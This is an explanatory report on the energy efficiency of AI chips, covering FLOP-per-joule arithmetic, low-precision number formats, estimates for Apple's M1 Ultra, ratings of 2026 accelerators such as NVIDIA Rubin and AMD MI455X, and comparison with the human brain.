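# Energy efficiency of AI chips and the human brain: FLOPS per watt, low-precision formats and the remaining gap

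## What does FLOPS per watt measure?

FLOPS per watt measures the energy efficiency of computer hardware. It is the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs each second, divided by the electrical power it draws. Engineers have long used it to rank supercomputers. It has also become the usual way to compare AI chips, because AI models consist almost entirely of arithmetic on large tables of numbers. Some people also use it to compare those chips with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Both comparisons need care, because one chip can have several correct figures, some ten times larger than others, and any figure for the brain depends on what is counted as an operation.

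### Operations, rates and joules

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating point numbers. Computers store these numbers in roughly the form of scientific notation, such as 6.02 × 10^23, with some significant digits and an exponent. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), uses this definition. A FLOP is an amount of work, and FLOP per second, written FLOP/s or FLOPS, is the rate at which a computer does that work.

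A watt is one joule of energy per second. Dividing a rate by a power therefore cancels the seconds:

(FLOP/s) ÷ W = (FLOP/s) ÷ (J/s) = FLOP/J

A watt is one joule per second, so "FLOPS per watt" and "FLOP per joule" are the same quantity. Take an imaginary accelerator, meaning a chip built for AI arithmetic, that performs 10^15 FLOP/s and draws 1,000 watts. Its efficiency is 10^12 FLOP/J, and each operation uses 10^-12 joules, or one picojoule. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) sets out an industry method for measuring the energy use of machine learning systems, which similarly divides samples processed per second by watts to get samples per joule. Because the seconds cancel, a very fast machine and a very slow one can be compared on the same scale.

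Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each entry in the result is a dot product, which the chip computes by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. Its basic step is D = A × B + C, called a multiply-accumulate (MAC). Many chips do the multiplication and addition in a single instruction and round only once, at the end, which is more accurate than rounding after each step. For example, squaring 1.0008 and subtracting 1 gives exactly 0.00160064. With five significant digits, a chip gets 0.0016000 if it rounds after each step and 0.0016006 if it rounds once.

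By industry custom, chip datasheets count one MAC as two FLOPs. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's export rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes this convention and includes a factor of 2 in its formula for scoring chips. Counting each MAC as one operation gives half the datasheet's number for the same hardware.

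### How a chip stores a number

A chip stores a floating point number in three fields. One bit holds the sign. The exponent field holds a power of two, shifted by a fixed amount (the bias) so that the field itself never goes negative. The mantissa holds the digits after the binary point. The digit before the point is normally 1, so the chip does not bother to store it. The value is:

(−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − bias)

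NVIDIA's *Floating-Point Computation*, a chapter in the company's programming guide, uses the number −192, which equals −1.5 × 2^7, as an example. The 32-bit format, FP32, adds a bias of 127 to the exponent, so the exponent field holds 7 + 127 = 134, or 10000110 in binary. The mantissa field records the fraction, one half, as a 1 followed by 22 zeros. Most numbers cannot be stored exactly. Two thirds, for example, has an endless binary expansion, so any format must round it.

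Exponent bits determine how large or small a number can get, and mantissa bits determine how finely the format distinguishes neighbouring numbers. The formats that matter for AI chips divide their bits as follows.

| Format | Bits per number | Sign / exponent / mantissa | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 1 / 11 / 52 | 1.8 × 10^308 |
| FP32 | 32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| TF32 | 19, held in 32 | 1 / 8 / 10 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
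| FP16 | 16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 1 / 2 / 1, plus 8 bits per 32 numbers | 6 × the scale |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 1 / 2 / 1, plus 8 bits per 16 numbers | 6 × the scale |

Some of these names are misleading. FP16 and BF16 both take 16 bits, but BF16 keeps the full exponent field of FP32 and so has fewer mantissa bits than FP16. TF32 has 19 working bits, not 32. According to *TF32*, a developer's reference page, NVIDIA introduced the format in 2020 with the A100 chip. The data are stored in memory as ordinary FP32, and the chip's matrix units reduce their precision on input, so TF32 speeds up the arithmetic but saves no memory. FP8 is a pair of formats, each with a label of the form ExMy, where x is the number of exponent bits and y the number of mantissa bits.

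Four bits leave almost no room. The 4-bit element, E2M1, can represent zero and the magnitudes 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. Its largest value is only twelve times its smallest nonzero one, as *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) points out, while the numbers inside a model spread far more widely. Chip makers get round this by storing numbers in blocks that share a scale. Darvish Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, describe the open standard for doing so, a joint effort of Microsoft, AMD, Intel, Meta, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. The conversion runs like this:

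1. Take a block of 32 numbers and find the one with the largest magnitude.
2. Choose a power of two as the scale, so that this largest number lands in the top of the 4-bit range.
3. Divide every number in the block by the scale and round each result to the nearest value that four bits can hold.
4. Store the 32 rounded values and the one scale. Multiplying them back together recovers an approximation of the originals.

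Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.3, so the rule gives a scale of 1/16. Dividing 0.3 by the scale gives 4.8, which rounds to 4, the nearest value the format can represent. Multiplying by the scale again gives 0.25. In the same block, 0.1 becomes about 0.094 and 0.01 becomes zero.

NVFP4, NVIDIA's variant, shrinks the block to 16 numbers and stores the scale in FP8, so it can take values between the powers of two. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) explains that FP8 covers a narrower range of scales, so the whole table of numbers also needs an FP32 scale. With that extra scale set to 1, the same block gets a scale of about 0.051, and 0.3 comes back as 0.305 and 0.1 as 0.102, while 0.01 is still rounded to zero.

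The bit counts are not whole numbers because blocks of numbers share scales. *MXCode* (2026) gives the storage per number as the element's bits plus the scale's bits divided by the block size, so MXFP4 takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits and NVFP4 takes 4 + 8/16 = 4.5. HiFloat4, a format for Huawei's Ascend chips, also takes 4.5 bits, with 32 bits of scales over 64 numbers, according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

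A "4-bit FLOP" is also only partly 4-bit. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips read 4-bit inputs, but they add the products at higher precision and output the result in FP32. The MX standard specifies the encodings but, as *CertiSum* (2026) notes, lets each manufacturer choose the precision of the running sums, so two companies' MXFP4 operations may not be quite the same.

Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less data movement, so a chip usually has a different peak rate for each format. NVIDIA lists its GB200 at four times as many operations per second in FP4 as in BF16, and its GB300 at six times. A FLOP/J figure is therefore of little use without its format. The Bureau of Industry and Security adjusts for format by multiplying a chip's rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length, so 600 trillion at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. This method is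 crude, but it stops a chip from looking twice as powerful because its maker quoted the rate at half the precision.

### Ratings that change while the chip stays the same

Three more choices change the figure. To see by how much, suppose the imaginary accelerator's 10^15 FLOP/s is a BF16 rating, at 1,000 watts.

A dense rating counts only the operations a chip carries out, while a sparse rating also counts those it skips because one input is zero. If half the inputs are zeros and the chip skips all of them, its sparse rating is double its dense one, and the example rises from 10^12 to 2 × 10^12 FLOP/J. A model without zeros to skip gets no benefit. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses only dense figures when it scores a chip, and dense ratings are the sensible basis for comparing a chip with anything else.

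Peak efficiency is the highest rate the hardware could reach in theory, divided by its rated power. Real workloads deliver less, often because the arithmetic units are waiting for data. Adding chips can lower efficiency further. When Tschand and colleagues compared fine-tuning runs of the language model Llama 2 70B on systems of three sizes, the larger systems finished sooner but used more energy, because their chips spent more time communicating and ran at a lower share of their peak, and the network switches also drew power.

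The rated power is usually too high as well, which partly offsets the error in peak FLOPS, though not reliably. Thermal design power, or TDP, is the sustained power that a chip's specification allows, and so the heat that its cooling must remove. Tschand and colleagues list the idea that TDP reflects actual power use among the field's common myths, and found that TDP often greatly overstates actual use. If a real model reaches 40% of the example chip's peak FLOPS while the chip draws 800 watts, the chip delivers 5 × 10^11 FLOP/J, half its peak efficiency.

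FLOPS per watt also depends on which equipment's power is counted. A chip relies on processors that feed it data, a network that links it to its neighbours, and equipment that removes its heat. Tschand and colleagues argue for measuring the full system, since different parts are busy at different stages of a job. Even then, differences in cooling can skew a comparison, because a fan-cooled server's power reading includes its fans, whereas much of the power for cooling a liquid-cooled server is used by the building's equipment. Data centre operators measure this building overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power entering the site divided by the power reaching the computers. MLPerf Power excludes PUE because it describes the building rather than the machine.

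If the example chip's share of its server and network draws another 400 watts and the building has a PUE of 1.2, the total is 1,440 watts, and the same workload gets about 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP/J. The accelerator's FP4 peak is four times its BF16 peak. Dividing the FP4 peak by the chip's rated power alone gives 4 × 10^12 FLOP/J, about fourteen times the workload's figure.

The brain's power use is most comparable to that of a complete machine, because its 20 watts cover memory, wiring and the upkeep of cells as well as any computing. That figure excludes the power used by the heart and lungs, which play a role similar to a building's cooling plant.

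Physics also sets a minimum for the energy side of the ratio. Under Landauer's principle, an irreversible operation such as erasing one bit must release at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules.

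### What a brain does instead

The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron has a cell body (the soma), branches called dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that sends them. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels down the axon to its many endings. Each ending meets another cell at a synapse, a junction with a thin gap. The spike can release chemicals into the gap, which open channels in the receiving cell and shift its voltage slightly up or down. Neuroscientists summarise the expected size of this shift in one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic event.

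Nothing in that sequence is a floating point operation, but a synaptic event resembles a MAC because an input arrives, a weight sets its effect, and the result is added to a running total. Counting each event as a MAC, and therefore as two FLOPs, is a modelling choice. In the literature that Carlsmith reviews, the most common method is to assign some unit of computation to each synaptic event and multiply by the number of events per second, often with little justification for the unit. Many authors use one operation per event. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, in one of his estimates, used a thousand to cover interactions among signals within the dendrites.

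Carlsmith explains the difficulty with an analogy. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge, and knows of only one existing bridge, can learn from it how many bricks would be enough if it is also made of brick. If it is made of steel, the number of bricks it is "equivalent" to depends on what the bricks are supposed to reproduce. They might only need to carry the same traffic, or they might have to copy the old structure part by part. The brain's FLOP/s is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean the computation sufficient to perform the same tasks by any method, or the computation needed to perform them somewhat as the brain does, and the two could differ greatly.

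Carlsmith asks only how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, assuming that the computer also has adequate memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. His estimate gives little information about the minimum needed, and it doesn't measure anything happening in brain tissue. Any figure for the brain's efficiency depends directly on this estimate. Counting ten times as many operations per synaptic event raises the brain's FLOP/J tenfold at the same 20 watts.

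## How efficient is the Apple M1 Ultra?

The M1 Ultra, a desktop chip that Apple released in 2022, performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP/J in FP32 based on the power used by its graphics processing unit (GPU) alone, the block with most of its arithmetic units. Based on the power used by the whole computer, it performs about 9 × 10^10 FLOP/J. The chip's Neural Engine, a separate block that runs only neural networks, reaches about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/J in FP16 on the work that suits it best. Apple's announcement doesn't include these figures, so they have to be estimated from ratings, power readings and tests of smaller chips in the same family.

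### The chip and its rated speed

Apple (2022) announced the M1 Ultra in March 2022 for the Mac Studio, a small desktop computer. It has two M1 Max chips side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose wiring carries 2.5 trillion bytes per second between them. The two chips have 114 billion transistors in total, and software treats them as one chip. The 20-core general processor (CPU), 64-core GPU and 32-core Neural Engine share up to 128 GB of memory.

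The GPU's usual rating of 21 trillion FP32 operations per second follows from its core count and clock speed. Hübner, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Apple vs. Oranges*, list the original M1, which has eight GPU cores, at 2.61 trillion FLOP/s and 1.27 GHz. That works out to 256 FLOPs, or 128 MACs, per core in each clock cycle. The Ultra has 64 cores of the same design, and AskGeek's *Apple M1 Ultra (64-core GPU) processor review* gives their clock as 1.296 GHz:

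64 cores × 256 FLOP per cycle × 1.296 × 10^9 cycles per second ≈ 21.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s

### How much power does it draw?

Apple says the M1 Ultra's GPU beats the fastest PC graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX 3090, while using 200 fewer watts. PCWorld and Digital Trends both pointed out that Apple's chart stopped at about 320 watts for a card that can draw 350 or more, so the claim to be faster was misleading. The chart still implies that Apple's GPU draws about 120 watts (320 minus 200).

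Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* gives the best measured figure, which is for the whole computer. A Mac Studio with the cheaper, 48-GPU-core version of the M1 Ultra drew a maximum of 215 watts at the wall while a test program worked the processor as hard as it could. The M1 Max model, with all 32 of its GPU cores, drew 115 watts, so double that, 230 watts, is a fair guess for a 64-core Ultra.

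Some published numbers are much less reliable. Kenyon and Capano (2022), in *Apple Silicon Performance in Scientific Computing*, list a TDP of 60 watts for the M1 Ultra, but their speed test measured a peak of 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 30,000 times the chip's rated speed. They call this figure implausibly large.

Real programs also fall short of the rated speed. LIP6, a computer science laboratory in Paris, ran a standard speed test on a 48-core M1 Ultra and got 7.7 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, about half of the 15.9 trillion its cores should reach at 1.296 GHz. Its results don't include power, so the last row below uses the machine's maximum power instead of a measured value.

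| Power | What it covers | FP32 rate | FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 W | Doubtful published TDP | 21.2 trillion, rated | 3.5 × 10^11 |
| 100 W | Round-number assumption | 21.2 trillion, rated | 2.1 × 10^11 |
| 120 W | GPU, from Apple's chart | 21.2 trillion, rated | 1.8 × 10^11 |
| 230 W | Whole computer, estimated | 21.2 trillion, rated | 9.2 × 10^10 |
| 215 W | Whole computer, 48 GPU cores | 15.9 trillion, rated | 7.4 × 10^10 |
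| 215 W | Whole computer, 48 GPU cores | 7.7 trillion, measured | 3.6 × 10^10 |

The figures for 100 and 120 watts are closest to how accelerator makers rate their chips, but they make the M1 Ultra look slightly more efficient by comparison, because they count only the GPU's power, while an accelerator's TDP also includes its memory. The whole-computer figures are fairer to compare with the brain.

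### What tests of the M1 family found

Hübner and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology measured speed and power in the same run. They tested the basic M1, M2, M3 and M4, but not an Ultra. Their program multiplied square FP32 matrices with 32 to 16,384 rows, repeating each size five times. They calculated speed by dividing the number of FLOPs by the running time. Multiplying two matrices with n rows takes n²(2n − 1) FLOPs, since each of the n² results needs n multiplications and n − 1 additions.

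For power they used powermetrics, a tool that comes with Apple's operating system. They started it, let it warm up for two seconds, reset its counter just before the multiplication and read it just after. These were their best GPU results:

| Chip | Process | GPU clock | Speed reached | GPU FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 5 nm | 1.27 GHz | 1.36 trillion FLOP/s | 2.1 × 10^11 |
| M2 | 5/4 nm | 1.39 GHz | 2.24 trillion FLOP/s | 4.0 × 10^11 |
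| M3 | 3 nm | 1.38 GHz | 2.47 trillion FLOP/s | 4.6 × 10^11 |
| M4 | 3 nm | 1.47 GHz | 2.9 trillion FLOP/s | 3.3 × 10^11 |

Efficiency depended on the software as well as the chip. These figures come from Apple's own matrix routines, and the two other GPU programs tested were about ten times less efficient on the same hardware.

The M1 row is the table's best guide to the Ultra, which has the same GPU cores at almost the same clock. Bryngelson (2026), in *Apple Neural Engine*, tested a closer match, the M1 Max, which is half of an M1 Ultra. Its GPU reached 7.3 trillion FLOP/s at 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP/J on a large matrix multiplication in FP16. Both results fit the assumption of 100 watts.

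Both rely on power readings from Apple's own instrumentation, which may be far off. Hübner and colleagues warn that powermetrics gives estimates and that Apple advises against using them to compare devices. *Powermetrics GPU power vs system DC power discrepancy on M4 Max*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes a heavy workload that raised the tool's GPU reading by 65 watts while the computer's total power rose by 179 watts. The gap varied with the amount of data moving around the chip. This is one user's report about a later chip, but applying the same ratio to the M1 Max result gives about 7 × 10^10 FLOP/J, close to the figures measured at the wall socket.

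### Why it beats data-centre GPUs in FP32 and loses at low precision

NVIDIA's newest data-centre GPU, Rubin, gets about 7 × 10^10 FLOP/J in FP32, a third of what the M1 Ultra's GPU achieves. The M1 Ultra's lead comes partly from its lower clock speed. A slower clock can run at a lower voltage, and the energy needed to switch a transistor circuit is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage by 20% cuts the energy per operation by about 36%. Apple gets its speed from many cores at about 1.3 GHz, whereas data-centre GPUs often run near 2 GHz because their owners want as much work as possible from an expensive chip. The same trade-off may also appear in the KTH results, where the M4 was 17% faster than the M3 but 28% less efficient. The M3 was in a fanless laptop and the M4 in a desktop with a fan, which may explain some of the difference.

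The M1 Ultra was more efficient than other chips of its time partly because of its manufacturing process. It used a 5 nm process, while the RTX 3090 used an 8 nm one, and smaller transistors need less charge to switch. Rubin's process is newer than the M1 Ultra's, so this can't explain the M1 Ultra's lead over Rubin.

The main reason is that a data-centre GPU does most of its arithmetic in dedicated matrix units, which an FP32 rating leaves out. Hübner and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on NVIDIA's GH200 and got 41 trillion FLOP/s from its ordinary FP32 units, but 338 trillion from its matrix units, called Tensor Cores, in the shorter TF32 format. The rated power has to allow for the matrix units, the memory and the links to other chips as well as the ordinary units. The M1 Ultra's GPU has no matrix units, so its power budget is for ordinary arithmetic.

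Matrix units use less energy per operation because they share work. An ordinary unit fetches new inputs from the chip's registers for every MAC, but in a matrix unit one fetched number feeds many multipliers, and one instruction starts a whole block of MACs. According to a measurement that the KTH group cites, NVIDIA's A100 from 2020 reached 7 × 10^11 FLOP/J with its matrix units, more than three times the group's result for the M1's GPU.

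The gap between the M1 Ultra and data-centre chips widens at lower precision. A data-centre chip's matrix units run faster with each cut in precision, down to FP4. Apple's M1-generation GPUs natively support FP32, FP16 and 8-bit integers, but lower precision doesn't seem to speed them up much. Bryngelson's FP16 figure of 7.3 trillion FLOP/s is below the M1 Max's FP32 rating of 10.6 trillion. A 4-bit model takes up less memory on these GPUs, but they have to expand the weights to a longer format before multiplying them.

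### The Neural Engine

Apple rates the M1 Ultra's Neural Engine at 22 trillion operations per second but does not state the number format or power consumption. The Neural Engine is separate from the GPU, and their similar ratings are a coincidence. The engine multiplies in FP16 and does little besides matrix arithmetic. The KTH group left it out because Apple offers no way to program it directly.

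Bryngelson, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, got around this by reverse-engineering Apple's private software and sending work directly to the engine. The table compares the M1 Max's engine and GPU in FP16.

| Task | Engine speed | Engine FLOP/J | GPU FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack of 16 image convolutions | 9.6 trillion FLOP/s | 2.1 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| Large matrix multiplication | 3.6 trillion FLOP/s | 7.8 × 10^11 | 1.9 × 10^11 |
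| Attention over 512 tokens | 1.8 trillion FLOP/s | 5.4 × 10^11 | 2.2 × 10^11 |
| Small matrix multiplication | 0.05 trillion FLOP/s | 1.7 × 10^10 | 2.7 × 10^10 |

The Neural Engine is best suited to convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across an image. The same few weights are used in many multiply-accumulate operations and can stay in the engine's own memory of about 2 MB. Large matrices don't fit in that memory, so the engine has to wait for data from main memory. On very small jobs, starting the engine takes about 0.23 milliseconds, much longer than the arithmetic itself. Language models depend mostly on large matrix multiplications and attention, so a fair figure for them is below 10^12 FLOPS per watt.

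These numbers deserve moderate confidence because they come from one author working through interfaces that Apple doesn't document, with an AI system helping to draft the text, and the power readings again come from Apple's tools. The book is also inconsistent about power, putting the engine's draw at full speed below 2.3 watts in one place and at 5.5 watts in a longer run that reached only 8.1 trillion FLOP/s. But the estimated peak of about 12 trillion FLOP/s per M1 Max is close to Apple's rating, which comes to 11 trillion for each half of the Ultra, and this suggests that Apple counts FP16 operations, with two per MAC. The convolution test gave similar results on an M2 and an M5, so 2 × 10^12 is probably right to within a factor of two for that task.

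The whole machine is less efficient than its engines alone. It uses 13 watts when idle, so two engines each sustaining 8.1 trillion FLOP/s at 5.5 watts would give about 7 × 10^11 FLOP/J at best. The engine is also less accurate than the GPU on large multiplications, with errors of up to 2.7% on the M1.

### What Apple has changed since

Apple added matrix units to its GPUs with the M5, announced in October 2025. The M5 has a "Neural Accelerator" in every GPU core and over four times the M4's peak GPU compute for AI (Apple, 2025). The M5 Ultra followed in August 2026. According to Apple (2026), it joins four dies, has up to 80 GPU cores, and delivers up to 4.5 times the M3 Ultra's peak GPU compute for AI and over six times the M1 Ultra's. The M3 Ultra also had 80 GPU cores, and graphics performance rose by only 1.4 to 1.8 times between the two chips, so most of the gain in AI compute must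 come from the new matrix units.

Apple (2026) reports a 9.8-fold gain over the M1 Ultra in its announcement of the computer that contains the chip. This matches Apple's figure for how fast a language model processes a prompt in one application. That test measures the whole system, so the sixfold figure is the better guide to the arithmetic alone.

Neither announcement gives a FLOP/s rating, a number format or a wattage. If "six times" refers to the M1 Ultra's 21 trillion FLOP/s, the M5 Ultra peaks at about 130 trillion, presumably in FP16 or a shorter format. Apple lists the M3 Ultra Mac Studio at up to 270 watts. If the M5 Ultra version draws the same power, it would get about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/J at the wall, roughly five times the M1 Ultra's figure.

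The Neural Engine's efficiency has improved far less, from 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J on the M1 Max to 2.3 × 10^12 on the M5 in Bryngelson's convolution test, although the M5's engine was faster. The M6, Apple's first 2 nm chip, has two Neural Engines and up to twice the peak compute of earlier ones, but Apple gives no power figure for them.

Shorter number formats save energy on the engine, mostly by reducing data movement. The engine expands compressed weights back to FP16 before multiplying, so the arithmetic stays the same. When Bryngelson ran a matrix multiplication limited by memory speed on an M2, switching the weights from FP16 to 4-bit integers cut the energy per run from 1.50 to 0.62 millijoules.

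## What do the leading accelerators of 2026 achieve per watt?

The best data-centre chips of 2026 peak at about 2 × 10^13 dense FLOP/J in 4-bit formats and a little over 2 × 10^12 in FP16. In FP32 they reach between 6 × 10^10 and 1.6 × 10^11, which is no better than the GPU in Apple's M1 Ultra. These figures include only the chip's own power. Including the power used by the rest of the machine or the building lowers the 4-bit figure to roughly 10^13.

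Chip makers publish speeds much more readily than power draw. Each ratio below divides a maker's rated peak speed by the best available power figure, and some of those power figures are much more reliable than others.

### Peak ratings, chip by chip

The table starts with NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, as a reference point. Chips at this level reach speeds measured in petaFLOPS (10^15 FLOP/s).

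| Chip | Power used | FP32, dense | FP16 or BF16, dense | FP8, dense | 4-bit, dense | 4-bit, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 700 W | 9.6 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.8 × 10^12 | no rating | no rating |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (GB200) | 1,200 W | 6.7 × 10^10 | 2.1 × 10^12 | 4.2 × 10^12 | 8.3 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^13 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 1,400 W | 6.0 × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 1.4 × 10^13 |
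| NVIDIA Rubin | 1,800 W, assumed | 7.2 × 10^10 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 2.8 × 10^13 |
| AMD MI355X | 1,400 W | 1.1 × 10^11 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^12 | 7.2 × 10^12 | no rating |
| AMD MI455X | 2,000 W, estimated | 1.6 × 10^11 | 2.5 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 2.0 × 10^13 | no rating |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 750 W | no rating | no rating | 6.7 × 10^12, type unstated | 1.3 × 10^13, type unstated | no rating |
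| Google TPU 8t | unpublished | no rating | no rating | no rating | 12.6 petaFLOPS, no ratio | no rating |
| Google TPU 8i | unpublished | no rating | no rating | no rating | 10.1 petaFLOPS, no ratio | no rating |

The most reliable power figures come from the chipmakers. NVIDIA specifies up to 700 watts for the H100, and AMD specifies a maximum of 1,400 watts for the MI355X, its previous flagship. Microsoft's *Maia 200* announcement gives over 10 petaFLOPS in FP4 and over 5 in FP8 within 750 watts for a chip designed to run trained models. Microsoft calls this the "SoC" (system on a chip) power and doesn't say whether it includes the memory stacks. If it doesn't include them, Maia's performance per watt is overstated relative to the other chips. The Blackwell figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*.

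Almost all the improvement since 2022 is in low-precision formats. Compared with the H100, Rubin performs a quarter fewer FP32 operations per joule, but about 1.6 times as many in FP16 and 3.4 times as many in FP8. Comparing the H100's FP8 rating with Rubin's 4-bit rating gives a sevenfold gain, but half of that comes from the change in format.

Blackwell Ultra shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, it runs FP8 and BF16 at the same speed as Blackwell but uses more power per chip. It is therefore about 14% less efficient than Blackwell in those formats, though about 29% more efficient in dense 4-bit arithmetic.

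### Sparse ratings in disguise

A sparse figure is easy to mistake for a dense one because the word "sparse" often appears in a footnote. NVIDIA's headline FP8 speed for the H100 is 3,958 trillion FLOP/s, but NVIDIA notes beneath it that the speed is half that without sparsity. Using the headline figure would double the H100's apparent FP8 efficiency to 5.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J.

Published Blackwell figures mix sparse and dense rates in the same way. NVIDIA lists a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips at 720 petaFLOPS in FP8, or 10 per chip. StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*, which compares the chip with AMD's and with Rubin, gives the dense rate of 5. Tom's Hardware lists 4.5 petaFLOPS for Blackwell and 10 for Blackwell Ultra, which makes FP8 speed appear to more than double even though the two chips have essentially the same FP8 hardware.

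There is also no standard factor for converting sparse ratings to dense ones. Sparse ratings used to be double the dense ones, and for Blackwell in 4-bit they still are. NVIDIA lists 1,440 petaFLOPS sparse and 720 dense for a 72-chip rack. For Blackwell Ultra, the sparse 4-bit rating is only a third higher than the dense one, and for Rubin it is 43% higher. Halving Rubin's sparse rating therefore gives a figure well below its dense speed.

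### Rubin, worked through

Most comparisons in 2026 start from the Rubin chip, but its power is hard to establish. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for the Rubin family does not list a TDP. The 1,800 watts per GPU figure appears only in the small print under two performance charts, as an assumption about a four-GPU server.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reports a claim by the investment bank KeyBanc that NVIDIA had raised the chip's power from 1,800 to 2,300 watts, partly to stay ahead of AMD. NVIDIA has not confirmed this. Both numbers could be right, since NVIDIA describes two fixed power settings for its GPUs, MaxP for the highest power and MaxQ for the most work per watt. That is a guess, and the table shows both numbers.

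| Rubin rating | Speed | FLOP/J at 1,800 W | FLOP/J at 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary units, dense | 130 trillion FLOP/s | 7.2 × 10^10 | 5.7 × 10^10 |
| FP32, emulated on matrix units | 400 trillion FLOP/s | 2.2 × 10^11 | 1.7 × 10^11 |
| TF32, dense | 2 petaFLOPS | 1.1 × 10^12 | 8.7 × 10^11 |
| FP16 or BF16, dense | 4 petaFLOPS | 2.2 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^12 |
| FP8, dense | 17.5 petaFLOPS | 9.7 × 10^12 | 7.6 × 10^12 |
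| NVFP4 "training", dense | 35 petaFLOPS | 1.9 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| NVFP4 "inference", sparse | 50 petaFLOPS | 2.8 × 10^13 | 2.2 × 10^13 |

In FP16 at 1,800 watts, each operation uses about 0.45 picojoules. The higher power figure lowers every FLOPS-per-watt ratio by 22%, which matters to someone buying a data centre but much less in a comparison with the brain, where the estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

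NVIDIA's two 4-bit ratings differ mainly in that the "training" figure is dense and the "inference" figure (for running a finished model) is sparse. NVIDIA attributes the higher, sparse figure to hardware that compresses data as it runs. The dense rating of 35 petaFLOPS is the one to compare with other chips.

Rubin's ordinary FP32 units are about a third as efficient as the GPU in Apple's M1 Ultra. NVIDIA also gives a higher FP32 peak, shown in the second row, for matrix multiplication, which Rubin's matrix units emulate by combining lower-precision operations. At that peak, the two chips are about equally efficient, at roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP/J.

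### Whole racks

A Rubin GPU can't do anything alone. NVIDIA's main product is the NVL72, a rack (a cabinet of equipment) holding 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 general-purpose processors, and the switches that join them. NVIDIA gives the rack a TDP of 227 kilowatts at the highest power setting, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from a company that builds these systems, sizes the cooling for the same number. The dense 4-bit calculation is:

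2,520 petaFLOPS ÷ 227 kW = 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/J

That is a little under 60% of the chip's own figure at 1,800 watts, because each GPU's share of the rack's power is about 3,150 watts. NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, a guide for data center designers, lists a higher rack TDP of 330 kilowatts without explaining the difference, which would cut the ratio to 7.6 × 10^12. The 227-kilowatt figure has better support because a system builder also uses it.

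AMD's Helios rack holds 72 of its new MI455X GPUs. AMD rates it at 2.9 exaFLOPS (2.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s) in MXFP4 and 1.4 exaFLOPS in MXFP8. StorageReview reports that the rack draws 225 to 245 kilowatts depending on the workload, and ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* cites AMD for the upper figure, as the heat that the cooling must remove. The MXFP4 rating works out to 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP/J at 245 kilowatts and 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP/J at 225 kilowatts.

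AMD and NVIDIA are roughly level per watt. AMD advertises a lead of up to 26% over Rubin, but that figure is for FP16. In dense 4-bit speed the lead is 15%, and per watt of rack power it is about 7%, less than the spread in Helios's own power range. AMD's comparison uses NVIDIA's dense rating, not the higher sparse one. The two 4-bit formats scale their numbers differently, and StorageReview advises treating both ratings as advertised peaks. Helios is also a reference design, and the racks that customers install may draw a different amount of power.

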